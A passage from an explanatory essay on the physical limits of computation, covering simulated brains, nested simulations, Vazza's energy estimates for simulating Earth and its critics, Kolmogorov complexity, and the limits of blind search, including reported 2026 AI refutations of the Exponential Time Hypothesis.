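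| Hardware | Brains at 10¹⁷ operations per second | Brains at 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 1 erasure per operation | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³³ |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 1.3 × 10³² |
| Landauer limit, 300 erasures | 4 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 2023 gates, 300 switches | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁵ |

The estimates differ by nearly 11 orders of magnitude, but even the smallest is more than 2 trillion times the present human population. In the last row, each simulated brain uses between 20 watts and 20 kilowatts, while a real brain uses about 20 watts. Reversible computers could run more brains than the first row allows by erasing less than one bit per operation.

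These figures are for brains running at normal speed. The same power could run twice as many at half speed, but the total amount of experience per second would be the same.

Memory could become a limit before power does. Suppose each simulated brain takes 10¹⁶ bits of memory. If the agent can store one bit per atom, as in Lloyd's design for ordinary matter, 1.3 × 10³⁰ brains need 1.3 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than half a percent of Mercury's mass. But 1.3 × 10³³ brains need about four times Mercury's mass.

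An agent with all the usable matter in the reachable universe could perform 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ erasures if it waited for the universe to cool. If each operation took one erasure and each brain needed 10¹⁷ operations per second, the agent could simulate the whole mental history of humankind about 10⁸³ times.

### Simulations inside simulations

A simulated civilization might build its own computers and run its own simulations. This adds no computing power, because the host computer has to carry out every operation those computers perform. If each level passes a fraction f of its computing power to the next, level n gets fⁿ of the host's. When f is one hundredth, the third level gets a millionth.

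Suppose a star-powered computer could run 1.3 × 10³⁰ brains. If each level passes on half of its computing, the hundredth level has just enough to run one brain. If each passes on a tenth, that happens at the thirtieth level, and for a hundredth at the fifteenth. When every level keeps the rest for itself, the shares add up to

(1 − f)(1 + f + f² + …) = 1.

Nesting therefore divides the computing power among more levels without adding to it.

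The number of worlds can still grow quickly. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) describes a scenario in which a simulated 23rd-century civilization runs thousands of 22nd-century simulations, each of which runs thousands of 21st-century ones. There could then be millions of simulated 21st centuries, but each would get very little of the host's computing power. If every civilization divides half of its computing power equally among 1,000 simulations, a world two levels down gets one part in 4 million.

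Simulated computers are also hard to fake. Bostrom notes that a simulation may have to represent them down to their individual logic elements, because simulated people can check the results. The host could save some work by reusing the answer when two simulated computers do the same calculation. But a new calculation still has to be done at the bottom level, however many levels of simulation lie above it.

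The host can refuse to do that work. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that simulators could limit how much computing a simulated civilization uses, or end the simulation when the civilization uses too much. Bostrom adds that ending the simulation needn't mean ending the individuals in it. Most simulated civilizations would then never run simulations of their own.

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) proves that we might be in a simulation that we ourselves are running. The proof uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene about programs that can work with their own code. Kleene's theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't increase the number of nested simulations a finite computer can run.

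### Leaving out the detail

Simulating physics usually means dividing space into small cells and updating them in small time steps. Halving the width of the cells requires eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, so it takes 16 times as much computation. Making the cells ten times wider cuts the computation by a factor of 10,000.

A simulation made for the people inside it can leave out most of the world. Bostrom suggests that the simulator could omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in a highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic details when someone looked through a microscope. Video games already create parts of a landscape only as the player reaches them. If the people inside noticed a mistake, the simulator could edit their memories or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene without it.

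Bostrom therefore expects the simulated brains to need most of the computing. He puts a person's sensory input at no more than about 10⁸ bits per second, compared with at least 10¹⁴ operations per second for the brain. Making the input convincing may take many operations per bit, but it would take about a million per bit to match even the lower estimate for the brain. At his higher estimate, the brains of everyone now alive would need 8 × 10²⁶ operations per second. Running them would take only 2.3 megawatts at the Landauer limit, with one erasure per operation, but about eight times humanity's present energy supply with the gates in the table.

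### How much energy a complete world would need

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) estimates the energy a simulator would need to reproduce the physical world itself. He uses the Bekenstein bound to find how many bits the universe or the Earth could contain, then multiplies that number by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at the current temperature of the cosmic microwave background.

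| Simulated system | Smallest detail | Bits | Energy in joules | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy it contains |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² | 140,000 Suns turned entirely into energy |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ | The Sun's output for two minutes |

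The first two rows assume detail down to the Planck length, which physicists expect to be about the smallest meaningful distance, though nobody has measured anything so small. For the third row, Vazza looks for the coarsest simulation that would still match observations. The IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects extremely energetic neutrinos, some of which have passed through the Earth. The highest-energy ones have a wavelength of about 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres, so he takes this as the largest cell size that could reproduce them.

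Storing the low-resolution Earth is feasible for an advanced civilization, but running it is much harder. Light crosses one of these cells in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so one simulated second takes more than 10³¹ steps. By Vazza's figures, a black hole just large enough to store the data would need between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, or 1.3 million to 100 million years, to compute each simulated second. (He gives 14 million years for the faster case because of a unit conversion error.) If each step could cover 10⁻²⁰ seconds of simulated time, around the shortest time anyone has measured, a simulated second would take minutes to hours.

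The estimates for full resolution are far too high for the Earth, since only black holes are known to reach the Bekenstein bound. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so describing it at ten bits per atom would take about 10⁵¹ bits, which happens to be close to Vazza's low-resolution figure. Vazza calls his estimates conservative, but he mentions his earlier finding that a few times 10¹⁶ bits can describe how the large-scale pattern of galaxies evolved.

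Quantum mechanics could raise the requirement again. To describe 300 interacting two-state particles exactly, an ordinary computer may have to store 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, numbers. Some news outlets reported a 2017 result about the difficulty of simulating certain quantum systems as proof that we don't live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that the simulators could use quantum computers or make up plausible measurements.

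### What Vazza's critics say

Bostrom thinks Vazza misses the point, because the simulation argument never required a complete physical world. A simulator needn't track every neutrino through the Earth if it can produce the right readings at the detector. Edge and Brown (2026) responded with a commentary in the journal that published Vazza's paper. A blog post by one of them, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, makes the same objection and quotes the physicist Tom Campbell on simulating the night sky: "Dots of light are cheap." *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View* proposes a simulation that updates only when something happens that an observer could notice.

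The two sides estimate very different things. Vazza's low-resolution Earth needs about 4 × 10⁸² single-bit updates for each simulated second, roughly 10⁵⁶ times the number of operations Bostrom allows for the brains of everyone alive.

*Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* does consider simulating only brains. Vazza accepts that physics can't rule out a simulation of one person, but argues that many people who share a world need a consistent model of it, which soon grows into a detailed model of the planet. The blog post objects that he asserts this without showing it. That criticism is fair, since a simulator has to track only what people have observed and what follows from it. But supporters of the criticism haven't calculated how much computing this tracking would take either, and a world full of scientists comparing their measurements could need a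 lot.

Another objection is that the simulators' universe might have different physics. Vazza tested this by generating a million universes at random, letting constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity vary over 20 orders of magnitude. In some of them, a power supply equivalent to one gigawatt was enough to run the low-resolution Earth in real time. This matters for whether we are living in a simulation, but it doesn't help an agent in our universe, which has to build its computers with the physics we have.

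Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no computer could simulate the universe. They rely on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and conclude that physics contains truths no algorithm can reach. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies with the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. No general method can predict, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down, but a computer can still work out each next step. Redden's reply seems right. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that some physical process produces results no computer can compute, and there is none so far.

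### Long outputs from short programs

A simulation can produce a huge amount of content from very little information. The Game of Life's rules fit into a few lines, yet on an unlimited grid some small patterns go on producing new shapes forever. A deterministic program, which makes no random choices, always does the same thing from the same starting point. To describe its state after t steps, we need only the program, its starting data and the number t. If the program and data take p bits, the description takes about

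p + log₂ t bits.

If a simulation's program and data total 1,000 bits, its output after 10¹²⁰ steps can be specified in about 1,400 bits. The output could fill every memory in the galaxy, but anyone with those 1,400 bits and enough time could reproduce it. Computer scientists call the length of the shortest program that produces something its Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, the simulation has added at most about 400 bits to the original 1,000, and those only record how many steps it has run.

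Random choices can give copies of a simulated world different histories. If a simulator gives each of a billion copies its own million random bits, describing all the histories takes up to 10¹⁵ additional bits.

An agent that wants all of a simulation's output available at once needs a physical state for every bit, even if a short program could produce that output. At 10⁸ bits per second, the sensory input of everyone who has ever lived comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁸ bits, which would fit in 1.6 tonnes of matter at one bit per atom. If the agent keeps only the program and its starting data, it saves nearly all of this memory, but it may have to repeat up to 1.6 × 10³⁷ operations to recover a scene.

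Whether memory or the number of operations limits an agent depends on its goal. An agent that wants the largest possible library needs memory for every book. An agent that wants as many lives as possible to have been lived can delete each one afterwards and reuse the hardware, so it is limited by the number of operations. Replaying a recording might not count as another life. For a system to be conscious, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* requires that the parts that would respond to different events play a real role in how it works, and a recording has no such parts.

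### What a large budget buys in a search

An agent could also use its operations to search through possibilities. In a blind search, a wrong candidate gives no clue about where the right one is, so the agent must try candidates one at a time. As in the search through all possible proofs, each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so B attempts cover only log₂ B bits. The table generously counts each attempt as a single erasure or gate switch.

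| Budget | Attempts | Bits searched | Whole characters of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's data centres for a year, with 2023 gates | 2.7 × 10³³ | 111 | 13 |
| The Sun for 5 billion years, at 300 K | 2 × 10⁶⁴ | 213 | 26 |
| Usable matter in the reachable universe | 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ | 400 | 50 |
| Lifetime total for one region | 5 × 10¹²² | 407 | 50 |

The largest budget is nearly 10⁹⁰ times the smallest, but the strings it can check are less than four times as long. If checking each candidate takes a million erasures, the length in the last row drops to 387 bits.

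Reversible computers could undo each failed attempt instead of erasing it. If they made one error per 10¹⁵ operations, they could perform about 10¹³⁶ operations within the lifetime total, which would extend the search to 451 bits. Quantum computers can search N possibilities in about √N steps, so they could at best double the number of bits.

The resources needed to list every program of a given length are a serious problem for the argument in *Dreams of AIXI*. A commenter on the essay points out that they grow exponentially with the length, and that our universe is too small to supply them. An agent that tried every program in turn would never get past about 50 characters, so it would never create a universe like ours unless that universe's laws and starting conditions could be written within that length.

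Most useful problems have some structure. A lock with 407 two-position switches may take 2⁴⁰⁷ attempts to open if it stays silent until every switch is right. If it clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, someone can set the switches one by one and open it in at most 407 moves.

Many hard problems seem to lie between the two locks, and nobody can be sure in advance how much structure they have. The 3-SAT problem is to find yes-or-no values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that even the best method needs time that grows exponentially with n, and many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed it.

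In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, reports that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The o(n) in its title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were √n, for example, a budget of 2⁴⁰⁷ steps would cover about 165,000 variables instead of 407. The two refutations don't guarantee an improvement that large, and they don't show that 3-SAT is easy. Neither helps with the silent lock, where ten times as much hardware lets an agent handle only about three more switches.
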